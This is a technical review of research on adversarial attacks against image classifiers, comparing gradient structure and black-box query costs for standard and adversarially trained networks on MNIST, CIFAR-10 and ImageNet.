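An attacker who uses only scores has to choose her search directions without knowing the gradient. She can infer from a low grid rank that the gradient has a simple form, such as a few patterns of rows and columns, but not which patterns. This could still help a method designed to search for simple grids, but it doesn't supply a fixed list of directions to probe. A low Jacobian rank is even less useful to her, because she would need the network's weights to find the few directions involved, and with the weights she could compute the gradient directly.

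If the covariance rank is low, the attacker can limit her probes to a small set of directions, provided she knows which ones they are. When the gradients are spread evenly over the same 1,000 directions at every image, she needs to probe about 10 of them at ρ/ε = 0.1, compared with 1,505 random directions in the full space. Learning these directions from the target would take many queries, so she takes them from a reference model, and the saving depends on how much the two models' directions overlap. For example, two linear classifiers with perpendicular weights each have a covariance rank of one, but knowing the gradient direction of one would not help her attack the other.

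The dimension of a subspace matters by itself only when the subspace is unrelated to the gradients. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confined PGD to k-dimensional subspaces and found that its success rose with ε(k/d)^(1/q), where q is 2 for an L2 budget and 1 for an L∞ budget. For L2 this is ε√(k/d), the same combination as in the one-step model for a random subspace. They needed only a simple linear classifier to derive the formula. An attacker who picks directions from a reference model hopes for a higher success rate than the formula predicts.

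A reference model can also help an attacker even if gradients at different images share no directions. She can compute the reference model's gradient at the image she is attacking, and if the two models' gradients agree there, that one direction can replace many random probes. A successful attack with a reference model is therefore weak evidence that the gradient covariance has low rank, unless the attacker fixed her search directions in advance.

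### Smaller singular values at each image

Of the four quantities, the Jacobian has the closest theoretical link to adversarial training. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) compares PGD with the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, until the vector converges to the direction the matrix stretches most. Similarly, each PGD step sends an image forward through the network and a gradient back.

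They proved that the two procedures coincide when the network is exactly linear throughout the perturbation budget, the attack maximises the size of the change in the scores, and its step size tends to infinity. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the largest stretch that the Jacobian can produce at each training image. Networks trained directly with this penalty were as robust to PGD as adversarially trained ones. A cruder penalty, on the largest singular value of each layer's weights, hardly helped.

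Roth and colleagues computed full singular value spectra for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, at 200 test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training made the singular values much smaller. In both standard and robust networks, adversarial perturbations of an image lined up with the strongest singular directions at that image.

Singular values can shrink without changing how many directions the gradients use. A Jacobian with singular values (3, 1, 1) has a participation ratio of 1.46, because the squared values make up 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11 of their sum. Halving all three values leaves these shares and the ratio unchanged, while reducing only the largest value to 1 makes the shares equal and raises the ratio to 3. Roth and colleagues report that the singular values shrink but make no claim about the shape of the spectrum, although the theorem might suggest the second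 kind of change because its penalty applies only to the largest value.

The size of the Jacobian affects the number of queries because it affects the distance to the decision boundary. If every gradient halves while the margins stay the same, that distance doubles and the attacker needs four times as many directions. But Roth and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the network's last hidden layer, before the final weights turn its features into class scores. Dividing those features by ten and multiplying the final weights by ten would shrink this Jacobian tenfold without changing the scores. We therefore can't tell from their spectra how far the boundary moved, though their attack results do confirm that the network became more robust.

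Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar difference in size on ImageNet, where robust models had much smaller loss gradients than standard ones. The gradient covariance removes this difference because it scales every gradient to length 1 before averaging.

### Singular values of a single perturbation

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to show in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations are low-rank, and used the result to build faster black-box attacks. Their measurements concern grid rank. They attacked 1,000 images per model with PGD and with C&W, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. For each colour channel, they recorded the relative change in the singular values.

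About 70% of the changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. For an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 on ImageNet, the changes clustered around zero even more tightly than for the standard models. Liu and colleagues take a cluster around zero as a sign of low rank, because it means the attack changed only a few singular values much. By that reading, the robust model's perturbations have a lower rank than the standard models' perturbations, whereas a simple loss of low-rank structure would predict a higher one.

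However, a small change in singular values is poor evidence of a low-rank perturbation. Shifting one channel of an image sideways by one pixel, with the last column wrapping round to the front, only reorders the columns, so every singular value stays the same. Yet the difference between the original and shifted channels can have rank 223.

The histogram also depends on which singular values an attack disturbs. Suppose a channel has singular values of 100, 10 and 0.5. A coarse perturbation that adds 1 to the first changes it by 1%, while a fine one that adds 1 to the last changes it by 200%. Both perturbations have rank one. Robust models' perturbations contain more low-frequency content on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the largest singular values of a photograph usually belong to broad, smooth patterns. A shift from fine to coarse patterns could therefore produce the tighter cluster without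 a change in rank. The models also differ in architecture. The standard ones were a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and a Vision Transformer.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 gives a practical reason for the same caution. *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports accuracy on attacked images after their singular values were replaced with those of the clean originals. Accuracy rose only slightly against PGD, so much of the harmful change must have been in the singular vectors. It rose considerably against C&W and AutoAttack. A histogram of singular values therefore misses more of a PGD perturbation than of a C&W one.

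Liu and colleagues also reconstructed C&W perturbations from the largest 20% of their singular values and vectors, about 45 of 224 per channel. The median L2 length was 2.27 for the original perturbations and 2.44 for the reconstructed attacks. Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so the reconstructed ones must have been changed further, most likely lengthened until they fooled the network again. If the margin is linear, the increase from 2.27 to 2.44 would mean that the largest fifth of the singular values held about 87% of the squared length. In a grid of pure random noise, the largest fifth holds about 54%, and a noise perturbation would have had to grow to about 3.1. If this reading is right, the perturbations were simpler than noise, but much less extreme than the phrase "top 20%" suggests.

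### What the proof of low rank establishes

Liu and colleagues support these measurements with a proof. Near an image, they treat the scores as linear. If the correct class leads its closest rival by a margin m, and w is the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the correct one, the smallest perturbation that closes the gap is

δ = (m / ‖w‖²) w

This perturbation is a multiple of w, which is a combination of two rows of the Jacobian. The Jacobian has one row per class, so the perturbation lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. The same holds for every gradient that PGD or C&W computes, because by the chain rule the gradient of any loss is a combination of the gradients of the scores.

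The argument is correct, but it describes the space for a single image. Another image has a different Jacobian and therefore a different space. The proof doesn't imply that these spaces overlap, and in the ball example they don't concentrate in any particular directions. With up to 1,000 dimensions per image, the bound allows the gradients of 151 images to span all 150,528 input dimensions. The Jacobian can also change from one step of an attack to the next.

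For a single smallest perturbation, the bound is almost uninformative, since any one vector spans a one-dimensional space. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could save memory by storing each perturbation as the product of two thin matrices, which requires a low grid rank. The bound of 1,000 doesn't limit grid rank either, because an ImageNet channel has a grid rank of at most 224 whatever the classifier does.

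Most importantly for query costs, the proof applies equally to standard and robust models, so it cannot explain why one should be harder to attack than the other. The claim that an attacker can find a useful subspace with a reference model depends on a separate hypothesis, that different models have similar subspaces. Liu and colleagues rely on their attack results to support this hypothesis.

### The rank of images and the rank of weights

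Two other results about rank come up in this context, and both seem to predict that robust models use fewer directions.

Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, simplified photographs by keeping only the k largest singular values in each colour channel, which blurs the image when k is small. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a standard ResNet-50 became much more accurate as k rose from 50 to 100, although the added detail meant little to a person. The robust ResNet-50 did not depend on that detail in the same way. It was more accurate than the standard network on heavily simplified images, by more than 20 percentage points at some ranks, and less accurate on unmodified ones. CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly, with accuracy levelling off at around rank 15.

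The ranks in this experiment are ranks of images. Removing detail from a photograph moves it in one direction, and the experiment tests how the network responds. The standard network's gradient must on average have some component along the discarded detail, which fits the finding that robust training removes sensitivity to fine patterns. But the discarded detail differs between photographs, so the result does not determine the rank of the gradient covariance.

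The rank of the weights is more directly connected to gradients. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* that adversarial training lowers the effective rank of a fully connected network's weight matrices. They define effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For four equal singular values, this definition gives 2 and the two formulas above give 4, so the paper's numbers are on a different scale.

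Backpropagation ends by multiplying by the first layer's weights, so every input gradient is a linear combination of the rows of that layer's weight matrix. Langenberg and colleagues' network had 784 inputs and 20 units in its first layer, so its gradients over all possible images span at most 20 dimensions. If adversarial training weakens some of those 20 rows or makes them more alike, the gradients will tend to use fewer directions, unless later layers compensate. The change in this network's weights suggests that its gradients do use fewer directions after adversarial training.

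The limit does not apply to convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies its filters at every position and usually has more outputs than the image has pixel values, so its gradients can point in any direction even if its weights are simple.

### Spectra of standard models

Direct evidence about covariance rank comes mostly from research on universal perturbations, single patterns that change the labels of many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced them and proposed an explanation. The paper collected the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary near many images, which are the gradient directions if the margin is linear, and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. It argued that if these directions were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as a random one. The universal perturbation it found was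 far smaller, so the paper hypothesised that a low-dimensional subspace captures much of what the directions have in common.

*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) finds a universal perturbation from a small batch of images by looking for a direction to which a hidden layer is especially sensitive. If a pattern computed from a few dozen photographs fools a network on thousands of others, the network must respond to that pattern similarly across images.

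That response can also come from curvature of the decision boundary, without shared gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, attribute it mainly to curvature. They found shared directions along which the boundary bends towards the images, and proved that small universal perturbations exist under such conditions. A step along one of these directions can cross the boundary even when it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient at the image. The success of a universal perturbation is therefore indirect evidence about covariance rank.

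Dohmatob and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues computed from 1,000 gradients of each of three small two-class networks, none of them adversarially trained. For each network, one eigenvalue was far larger than the rest. A step along the corresponding direction fooled the network on a share of new images that grew rapidly with the budget. The researchers had subtracted the mean gradient, so the eigenvalues may understate how much the gradients have in common.

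*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018), which also studies a standard classifier, gives the opposite impression. It reports the full covariance of adversarial perturbations over a test set. The correlation between two pixels fell with distance much faster in the perturbations than in the images. Short-range correlations imply many directions. For example, on a 28 × 28 grid where all pixels vary equally and the correlation halves with each step across or down, the participation ratio is about 293 of a possible 784. If the correlation falls by only a tenth per step, the ratio is about 12.

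The two impressions may be compatible. A shared pattern that accounts for 10% of the gradients' squared length, spread evenly over the image, adds a correlation of only about 0.1 between distant pixels, which is easy to miss beside the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. The gradients of a standard model could therefore have a few shared directions that stand out above many weak ones. Such a spectrum helps an attacker mainly when the decision boundary is close.

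An effective rank calculated from the average frequency spectrum is an upper bound on the effective rank of the gradient covariance. This is because the diagonal of the covariance matrix in the frequency basis contains the average power of each wave, and the eigenvalues of the matrix are always at least as unequal as its diagonal entries. Adversarial training concentrates CIFAR-10 gradients at low frequencies, so it lowers this bound. But the actual effective rank may be well below the bound in a standard or a robust model, so the robust model could still have the higher effective rank.

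### One comparison on handwritten digits

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compared a standard and a robust model directly. They attacked MNIST test images with a single step along the sign of the gradient, placed the perturbations side by side in a matrix, and computed its singular values. The values fell off quickly for the standard network, a small convolutional one, and more slowly for the adversarially trained network.

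Gupta and colleagues then drew random perturbations from the span of the first five singular vectors and tried them on images not used to compute the vectors. These perturbations fooled the standard network on 36% of images and the robust network on 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the perturbations of adversarially trained models do not share directions.

The slower decay is the best direct evidence that adversarial training spreads gradients over more directions. All the perturbations in the matrix have about the same length. The matrix's squared singular values, scaled to sum to 1, therefore form a spectrum much like that of the gradient covariance, and a greater distance to the decision boundary would not by itself change that spectrum. The fooling rates are much weaker evidence, because a greater distance would lower them even if all the images shared the same directions.

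Taking signs complicates the result because it gives tiny gradient values the same weight as large ones. If robust training reduces the gradient to almost nothing on the blank background of a digit, the signs there may be close to arbitrary and would add to the matrix many weak directions that contribute little to the gradient itself. MNIST is also an unusual dataset, with plain backgrounds and nearly black-and-white pixels.

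Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the boundary between two classes is flat. They found points on it by moving from an image towards an adversarial version of it, then fitted a plane to the points. For the standard network, the predicted R² was at least 0.9 for 38 of 81 pairs of classes (a perfect fit scores 1). For the robust network, no pair reached 0.9, and most values were close to zero. This is consistent with the finding that robust networks are more nearly linear around each image, because a boundary can be almost flat near every image and still face a different way at each, as a high covariance rank would require. However, the fits for the robust network may have used fewer points, because one-step attacks towards a chosen class probably succeed less often on a robust network.

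### Do different models share their directions?

For standard models, the same work gives good evidence of overlap. Gupta and colleagues built one perturbation per class for ImageNet networks by removing a network's nonlinear parts and taking the gradient of the remaining network. With an L∞ budget of 10/255, the perturbations from a ResNet-18 fooled that network on 43.6% of images. The same perturbations fooled four other networks on 33.3% to 49.4% of images, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations. The attacker has to know each image's correct class to choose the right perturbation.

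The patterns' success rate varied greatly by class. On the VGG-16 network it averaged 46%, but it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. Each class's rate differed by only about 11 percentage points on average between VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so the easy classes are largely the same for both networks.

That comparison included no robust ImageNet models, and the evidence for robust models is indirect. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examines which changes to an image leave a network's last hidden layer unaffected. On CIFAR-10, standard networks of different architectures shared these invariances to varying degrees, but adversarially trained networks shared them to a high degree even across architectures. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) studies the same question and cites a paper by Jones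 and colleagues. According to that paper's title, similarity between architectures increases with robustness.

If two networks are insensitive to the same changes to an image, their gradients at that image can differ in fewer directions. Robust models may therefore overlap more than standard ones, contrary to the idea that adversarial training destroys the overlap. But these comparisons concern features at the same image, and they don't show whether directions from one set of images would work for another, or whether a standard reference model would help predict the gradients of a robust target.

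### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have published the spectra of the gradient covariance for matched standard and robust models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This is the central gap in the evidence for the proposed explanation of query costs. The explanation holds only if adversarial training raises the covariance rank or reduces the overlap with the attacker's reference model. The MNIST result supports a higher rank, but the frequency measurements on CIFAR-10 and the low-rank weights suggest the opposite.

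The measurement would take little computation. One gradient at each of 1,000 images gives 499,500 pairs, and the average squared cosine over those pairs gives the participation ratio directly. The same average over pairs with one gradient from each of two models, taken at different images, would measure how well either model's gradients would serve as search directions against the other. Averaging separately over pairs of images from the same class would show how much an attacker gains from knowing the label.

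The pairs have to exclude each gradient's comparison with itself, which always has a cosine of 1. A spectrum computed in the usual way from 1,000 gradients includes those comparisons and can't show more than 1,000 directions. A true participation ratio of 10,000 would be estimated at about 909. For gradients with no shared structure in 150,528 dimensions, the estimate would be about 993. A large difference between a standard and a robust model could therefore almost disappear from a plot of that spectrum.

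## Attack benchmarks: how much harder robust models are

Few researchers have measured gradient spectra on matched standard and robust models, but many have published attacks on such models. Their results should show how many more queries an attacker needs against a robust model, which is the increase that distance and shared directions together have to account for. The average number of queries per successful attack, the usual summary, tends to understate this increase.

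### What an average query count leaves out

Suppose an attacker tries the same ten images on a standard and a robust model. She needs 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 120, 150, 220, 380 and 900 queries respectively to succeed on the standard model. The first eight images each take ten times as many queries on the robust model. The last two have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, so no number of queries is enough.

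| How the average is taken | Standard | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only, cap of 1,000 | 200 | 460 | 2.3 |
| Failures charged the cap of 1,000 | 200 | 730 | 3.7 |
| Successes only, cap of 10,000 | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| Failures charged the cap of 10,000 | 200 | 2,720 | 13.6 |
| Images where both attacks succeed, cap of 1,000 | 46 | 460 | 10 |

With a cap of 1,000 queries, the attack on the robust model succeeds only on the five images that need the fewest queries. These take 460 queries on average, so attacking the robust model appears to take 2.3 times as many queries, although it takes ten times as many for every image that can be attacked.

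One correction charges each failure the full cap. If F is the failure rate, then

corrected average = (1 − F) × (average over successes) + F × cap

Most papers publish all the data needed to calculate this measure. It prevents an attack from appearing to need few queries because it stopped without succeeding on the hard images, but the result depends heavily on the query cap. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the ratio from 3.7 to 13.6. Higher caps would raise it further, because the attacker always uses the full cap on the two impossible images.

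Comparing only the images on which both attacks succeed gives the right factor of ten here, but it leaves out the other images. The median over all ten images, with failures ranked last, also gives ten at a cap of 10,000 queries. At a cap of 1,000, only half of the attacks on the robust model succeed, so the median is unknown. Reporting the success rate at several caps alongside that of a strong white-box attack is more informative, because the white-box rate estimates how many images any attack could break.

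The distortion is large in real data too. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their method, Square Attack, with a version of SimBA on a standard ResNet-50, using an L2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. SimBA failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on 0.7%. On the images where each succeeded, SimBA averaged slightly fewer queries, 582 against 616 for Square Attack. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the averages to about 1,780 for SimBA and 680 for Square Attack. On the images that these two attacks and a third could all break, Square Attack averaged only 287 queries, so more than half of its 616-query average came from a small number of difficult images.

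*Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) surveys twenty black-box attacks and argues that success rates from different papers are comparable only when the attackers face the same constraints. A perturbation budget of 0.05, common in older ImageNet work, is 3.2 times the 4/255 used in newer work. The number of queries needed varies with the square of the ratio of distance to perturbation budget, so the larger budget reduces it about tenfold. An attacker who also has a cap of 10,000 queries instead of 1,000 has roughly a hundred times as many queries relative to the number needed.

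### How Square Attack searches

Square Attack needs no reference model and estimates no gradient, so it is a useful test of how hard a model is to search. Under an L∞ budget it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and in each stripe raise or lower each colour by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, flip a coin and set the change everywhere in the square to +ε or −ε.
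3. Submit the result. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 × 224 image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to about 3 pixels wide after 8,000 queries. Throughout the attack, every pixel value is changed by the full budget, except where that would take it outside the valid range.

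Using squares greatly reduces the number of queries. On a standard ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced each square with the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign. The average rose from 73 queries to 401, and the median from 11 to 48. Every version succeeded on every image, so these averages are safe to compare. They attribute the advantage of squares to the small filters of convolutional networks, which respond most when a change covers the whole filter.

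Square Attack is therefore a structured search, and adversarial training could in principle remove its advantage. The experiment suggests that if a robust network's gradients matched squares no better than scattered pixels, the attack would need about 5.5 times as many queries at the same distance. The frequency measurements make a complete loss of the advantage unlikely, because robust gradients are smoother than standard ones and should suit large uniform patches at least as well.

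The stripes are a better candidate for a shared weakness that robust models lose. On a standard VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the median number of queries was 1, so the first random set of stripes was enough for at least half of the images. A striped pattern has one free value per column and colour. That makes 672 values, less than half a percent of the image's 150,528 dimensions. Random stripes could hardly work so often unless those few dimensions captured far more than their share of the gradient on many images. This is good evidence for a shared subspace in a standard network, and finding that subspace requires no reference model.

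Robust networks probably resist the stripes better because they are less sensitive to fine patterns. On the ResNet-50, starting from random values instead of stripes raised the median number of queries from 11 to 26 and the average from 73 to 91. If the stripes stopped helping, a typical image would therefore take roughly twice as many queries, but the proportional increase for a hard image would be much smaller.

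### One architecture, trained both ways

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested thirteen black-box attacks on a standard and a robust ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an L∞ budget of 4/255. Square Attack, capped at 1,000 queries, was the most successful against the robust network, succeeding on 16.05% of images.

AutoAttack, which has access to the network's weights, succeeded on 43.84% of images. It includes Square Attack, so it should break nearly every image that Square Attack breaks. If so, Square Attack found an adversarial example for about 37% of the images known to have one. The 56.16% of images that AutoAttack could not break make up two thirds of Square Attack's failures. Square Attack's failures therefore do not all reflect a high query cost, because most of the images it failed on probably have no adversarial example to find.

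The success rates that Djilani and colleagues report must cover only images the network originally classified correctly, although their definition, the share of inputs whose prediction changes, might also include images it got wrong. Under AutoAttack, the robust ResNet-50 still classified 34.96% of all images correctly. If the 43.84% success rate covers only images it originally got right, its clean accuracy was 34.96 / 0.5616, or about 62%, which is plausible. If the rate covers all images, and each success turns a correct prediction wrong, clean accuracy was 34.96 + 43.84, or 78.8%. The same addition for their robust ResNet-18 gives 75.9%, which is more than an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 achieves.

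Square Attack's success rate on the standard network is less clear. Djilani and colleagues report 79% for two different settings, which can't both be right. In one passage, it is the result with a budget of 16/255 and twice the queries, where the gap between the two networks narrows, which suggests that it belongs to the robust network. In their summary, the rate falls from 79.04% to 16.06%, which suggests that 79.04% belongs to the standard network at 4/255. The second reading fits better with their remark that TREMBA, an attack that uses reference models, was the only one to pass 30% on the robust network at very large budgets. They also state that nearly all the attacks, including Square Attack, passed 40% on the standard network at 4/255. The safe conclusion is that Square Attack's success rate fell from above 40% on the standard network to 16% on the robust one.

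If 79% is the right starting point, the fall by a factor of 4.9 is explained by two changes of similar size. The number of images that can be broken at this budget fell by a factor of 2.3 from the standard network, where white-box attacks break practically all of them. The share of breakable images that Square Attack broke within 1,000 queries fell by a factor of 2.2, from about 79% on the standard network to 37% on the robust one.

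Even the second part can arise without any loss of shared directions, because many of the robust network's breakable images need a perturbation nearly as large as the budget allows, and any search takes longer on such images.

### Stronger robust models

Djilani and colleagues also attacked larger and more recent robust networks. The three ResNets in this table had plain adversarial training. The others, two modern convolutional networks (ConvNeXt) and two transformers (Swin), also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

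| Robust network | AutoAttack succeeds | Square Attack succeeds | Square Attack as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 33% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 33% |

AutoAttack's success rate halves from the top of the table to the bottom, while the last column falls only from 41% to 33%. More than doubling the size of the ConvNeXt and Swin networks made almost no difference to Square Attack. The ResNets differ from the other models in both training and architecture, so we can't separate their effects from this table. *BlackboxBench* also found that ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and linked this to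 their smoother decision boundaries.

A simple model accounts for the steady last column. Suppose that 1,000 queries are enough to break any image whose L∞ distance to the boundary is below some fraction of the budget, and that the breakable images' distances are spread evenly between zero and the full budget. Square Attack then breaks that same fraction of the breakable images, however many there are. The fraction would be 0.41 for ResNet-18 and 0.33 for Swin-L. Since the number of queries needed grows with the square of distance, an image at a given distance would need about 1.5 times as many on Swin-L. This increase is modest given how much the two networks differ in robustness, which suggests that stronger defences mainly reduce the number of images near the boundary.

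Success rates fell much more for attacks that take their directions from standard reference models. BASES, which uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight it gives each of ten reference networks, fell from 81.08% on the standard ResNet-50 to 2.83% on the robust one. TREMBA, which searches the inputs of a generator trained to fool four standard networks, fell from 89.56% to 3.56%. The rates fell by factors of about 29 and 25, compared with at most 4.9 for Square Attack.

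One would expect that gap if a standard network's gradients no longer match the target's, but greater distance can also make a small search space fail.

One target helps to separate the effect of matching gradients from the effect of distance to the boundary. It combines a robust Swin-L with a standard ConvNeXt, and AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of its images, almost the same as the 25.98% for a robust Swin-L alone. But BASES succeeded on 4.77% of images for the combination and 1.26% for the Swin-L, and TREMBA on 2.94% and 1.25%. With white-box robustness nearly equal, these attacks, which are guided by standard networks, succeeded two to four times as often when the target contained a standard network. This is some of the clearest evidence in these benchmarks that the match between gradients matters apart from distance. It isn't conclusive, because equal success rates at one budget don't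 guarantee that individual images lie equally far from the boundary.

Extra queries helped these attacks only a little. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, doubling the queries raised TREMBA's success on the robust ResNet-50 from 32.67% to 37.79% and that of BASES from 13.76% to 14.05%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect negligible, although TREMBA's relative gain is about a sixth. Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 had raised TREMBA's success from 9.52% to 32.67%. A larger perturbation budget makes more images breakable and lets rougher directions succeed. Extra queries can't do either once the attacker has found the best direction in the search space.

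Djilani and colleagues published no comparable test of Square Attack alone with twice the queries. Square Attack can reach any pattern within the perturbation budget, so TREMBA's result is a poor guide to how Square Attack would perform with 2,000 queries.

### Raising the cap

With enough queries, Square Attack can come very close to the strength of a white-box attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two robust MNIST networks with an L∞ budget of 0.3, allowing 20,000 queries per run and up to 50 runs per image, or as many as a million queries per image. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% under the best white-box attack known at the time. Another network, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, kept 92.58%, compared with 93.33% under the best earlier white-box attack.

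On those networks, an attacker who sees only scores can break almost every image that an attacker with the weights can. The cap of 1,000 queries is probably a large part of why Square Attack breaks only 37% of the breakable images on a robust ImageNet network. But MNIST images have only 784 pixels, so a million queries might not close the gap on ImageNet.

A high failure rate can also reflect a weak attack. The same paper reports attacks with an L2 budget of 2 on robust MNIST networks trained against L∞ perturbations. With a cap of 10,000 queries, accuracy was 95.9% under SignHunter (which searches for the gradient's signs), 87.6% under SimBA, 80.1% under Bandits (the gradient-estimation method from *Prior Convictions*) and only 16.7% under Square Attack. Even PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy at 59.8%, because these networks mask their gradients against L2 attacks.

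For most of the images, an adversarial example could be found within the same cap, but the first three attacks alone would have suggested that attacking the networks takes an extremely large number of queries. An increase in queries under a single attack is therefore weak evidence about the model.

### Counting queries on CIFAR-10

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) counted the queries that PGD and Square Attack sent to a standard and a robust ResNet-18, one of the few direct counts for a matched pair. They wanted to know how easily a monitoring system could notice an attack in progress. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and each average covers 100 trials on images that the network originally classified correctly.

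| Attack | Standard, mean queries | Robust, mean queries | Accuracy left, standard | Accuracy left, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.66 ± 0.97 | 20.82 ± 2.51 | 2.25% | 51.59% |
| Square Attack | 63.35 ± 11.27 | 71.59 ± 14.03 | 42.67% | 81.32% |

PGD took about three times as many queries on the robust network. Square Attack took only 13% more, and the intervals overlap, so the count alone is not evidence that adversarial training made Square Attack need more queries.

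Without an attack, the standard network classified 93.07% of images correctly and the robust one 82.60%. Square Attack caused errors on about 54% of the images the standard network had classified correctly, and on less than 2% of those the robust network had.

The query counts and the accuracy figures can't describe the same fixed-budget attack. Eykholt and colleagues report that all 100 query-counting trials succeeded for each attack and each network, yet the robust network kept more than half of its accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The simulation called the attack repeatedly until the label changed. If each call started from the previous result with a fresh budget, the total change could have grown past 8/255. The PGD counts fit this explanation. They work out to three queries per round, and at a step of 2/255 per round, the robust network's average of 6.94 rounds adds up to about 14/255.

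The query counts are therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is under a fixed budget. On this reading, the PGD counts are more useful as a rough measure of distance to the decision boundary. PGD took 2.22 rounds on the standard network, a path of about 4.4/255. The robust network's boundary would be about three times as far away, though a path in whole steps overestimates short distances.

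### What distance alone predicts

Distance affects query cost even within a single model. *BlackboxBench* found images that were hard to break with any of its query-based attacks, and one important reason was that they lay far from the decision boundary. The evidence comes from plots of the regions that the model assigns to each class, so it supports the cost formula's prediction that cost rises with distance but doesn't test the exponent.

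Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues report the perturbation budget at which PGD fools half the images, which can serve as the median distance to an adversarial example. The robust network's median was 2.9 times the standard network's on CIFAR-10 (0.023 against 0.008) and 3.2 times on MNIST. Squaring these ratios gives the increase in queries expected from distance alone for the median image, about eightfold on CIFAR-10 and tenfold on MNIST. Because the distances are rounded, the CIFAR-10 increase could be between sevenfold and tenfold. PGD may also miss the nearest adversarial example, which would make either network's measured distance too large.

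For a gradient whose entries vary like random noise, the L∞ formula for the number of queries becomes d(r/ε)², where d is the number of input dimensions, r is the L∞ distance to the boundary, and ε is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, an unstructured search would need about 200 queries for the median image on the standard network and 1,650 on the robust one. A cap of 1,000 queries would hide most of that difference, because the median image on the robust network would count as a failure.

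An eightfold increase is larger than the 5.5-fold reduction in queries from using squares instead of scattered pixels on the standard ImageNet network. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different datasets and attacks, but it suggests that distance can easily increase the number of queries by more than losing that kind of structure entirely would.

Djilani and colleagues' result for the robust ResNet-50 allows a rough check on ImageNet. If the distances of the breakable images are spread evenly, a success share of 37% means that 1,000 queries are enough to break images up to r/ε = 0.37. An unstructured search in 150,528 dimensions would need about 20,000 queries to reach that distance. Square Attack behaves as if the image had only about 7,500 dimensions, so the robust network's gradients must still have considerable structure that suits square patches.

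The estimate is crude. Images probably become more common towards the edge of the budget, as they do in the L2 results of Ganz and colleagues, and allowing for this lowers the effective dimension further, to around 4,300. A gradient concentrated on a small part of the image would also reduce the number of queries needed under an L∞ budget, even without any preference for squares. Both corrections make a robust gradient easier to search than the formula for random noise predicts, so neither supports the idea that adversarial training leaves the attacker with an unstructured gradient.

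The same numbers can be used in a test that requires no new attacks. On the robust ResNet-50, Square Attack gets as far as 0.37 × 4/255, or about 1.5/255, with 1,000 queries. If the standard ResNet-50 were equally hard to search at a given distance, Square Attack's success rate on it would equal the share of images within 1.5/255 of the boundary. A white-box attack limited to perturbations of that size can measure this share. If the share were above 79%, distance would more than account for the fall in success. If it were lower, the robust network would have to be harder to search at equal distance, as the shared-direction explanation predicts. The first outcome seems more likely because standard ImageNet networks usually fail against very small perturbations, but the test also depends on whether 79% really is Square Attack's success rate on the standard network.

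## Experiments that change the search directions

Comparing attacks on a standard and a robust model changes the boundary distance and the structure of the gradients at the same time. An experiment that keeps the target model fixed and changes only the attacker's search directions holds the distance constant. In the one-step model, restricting a search of all d dimensions to a k-dimensional subspace that captures a share s of the gradient divides the cost by

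saving = ds/k

The ratio ds/k doesn't depend on distance. If adversarial training destroys the directions that models share, a subspace learned from other models should save many queries on a standard target but almost none on a robust one, where the ratio would fall towards 1.

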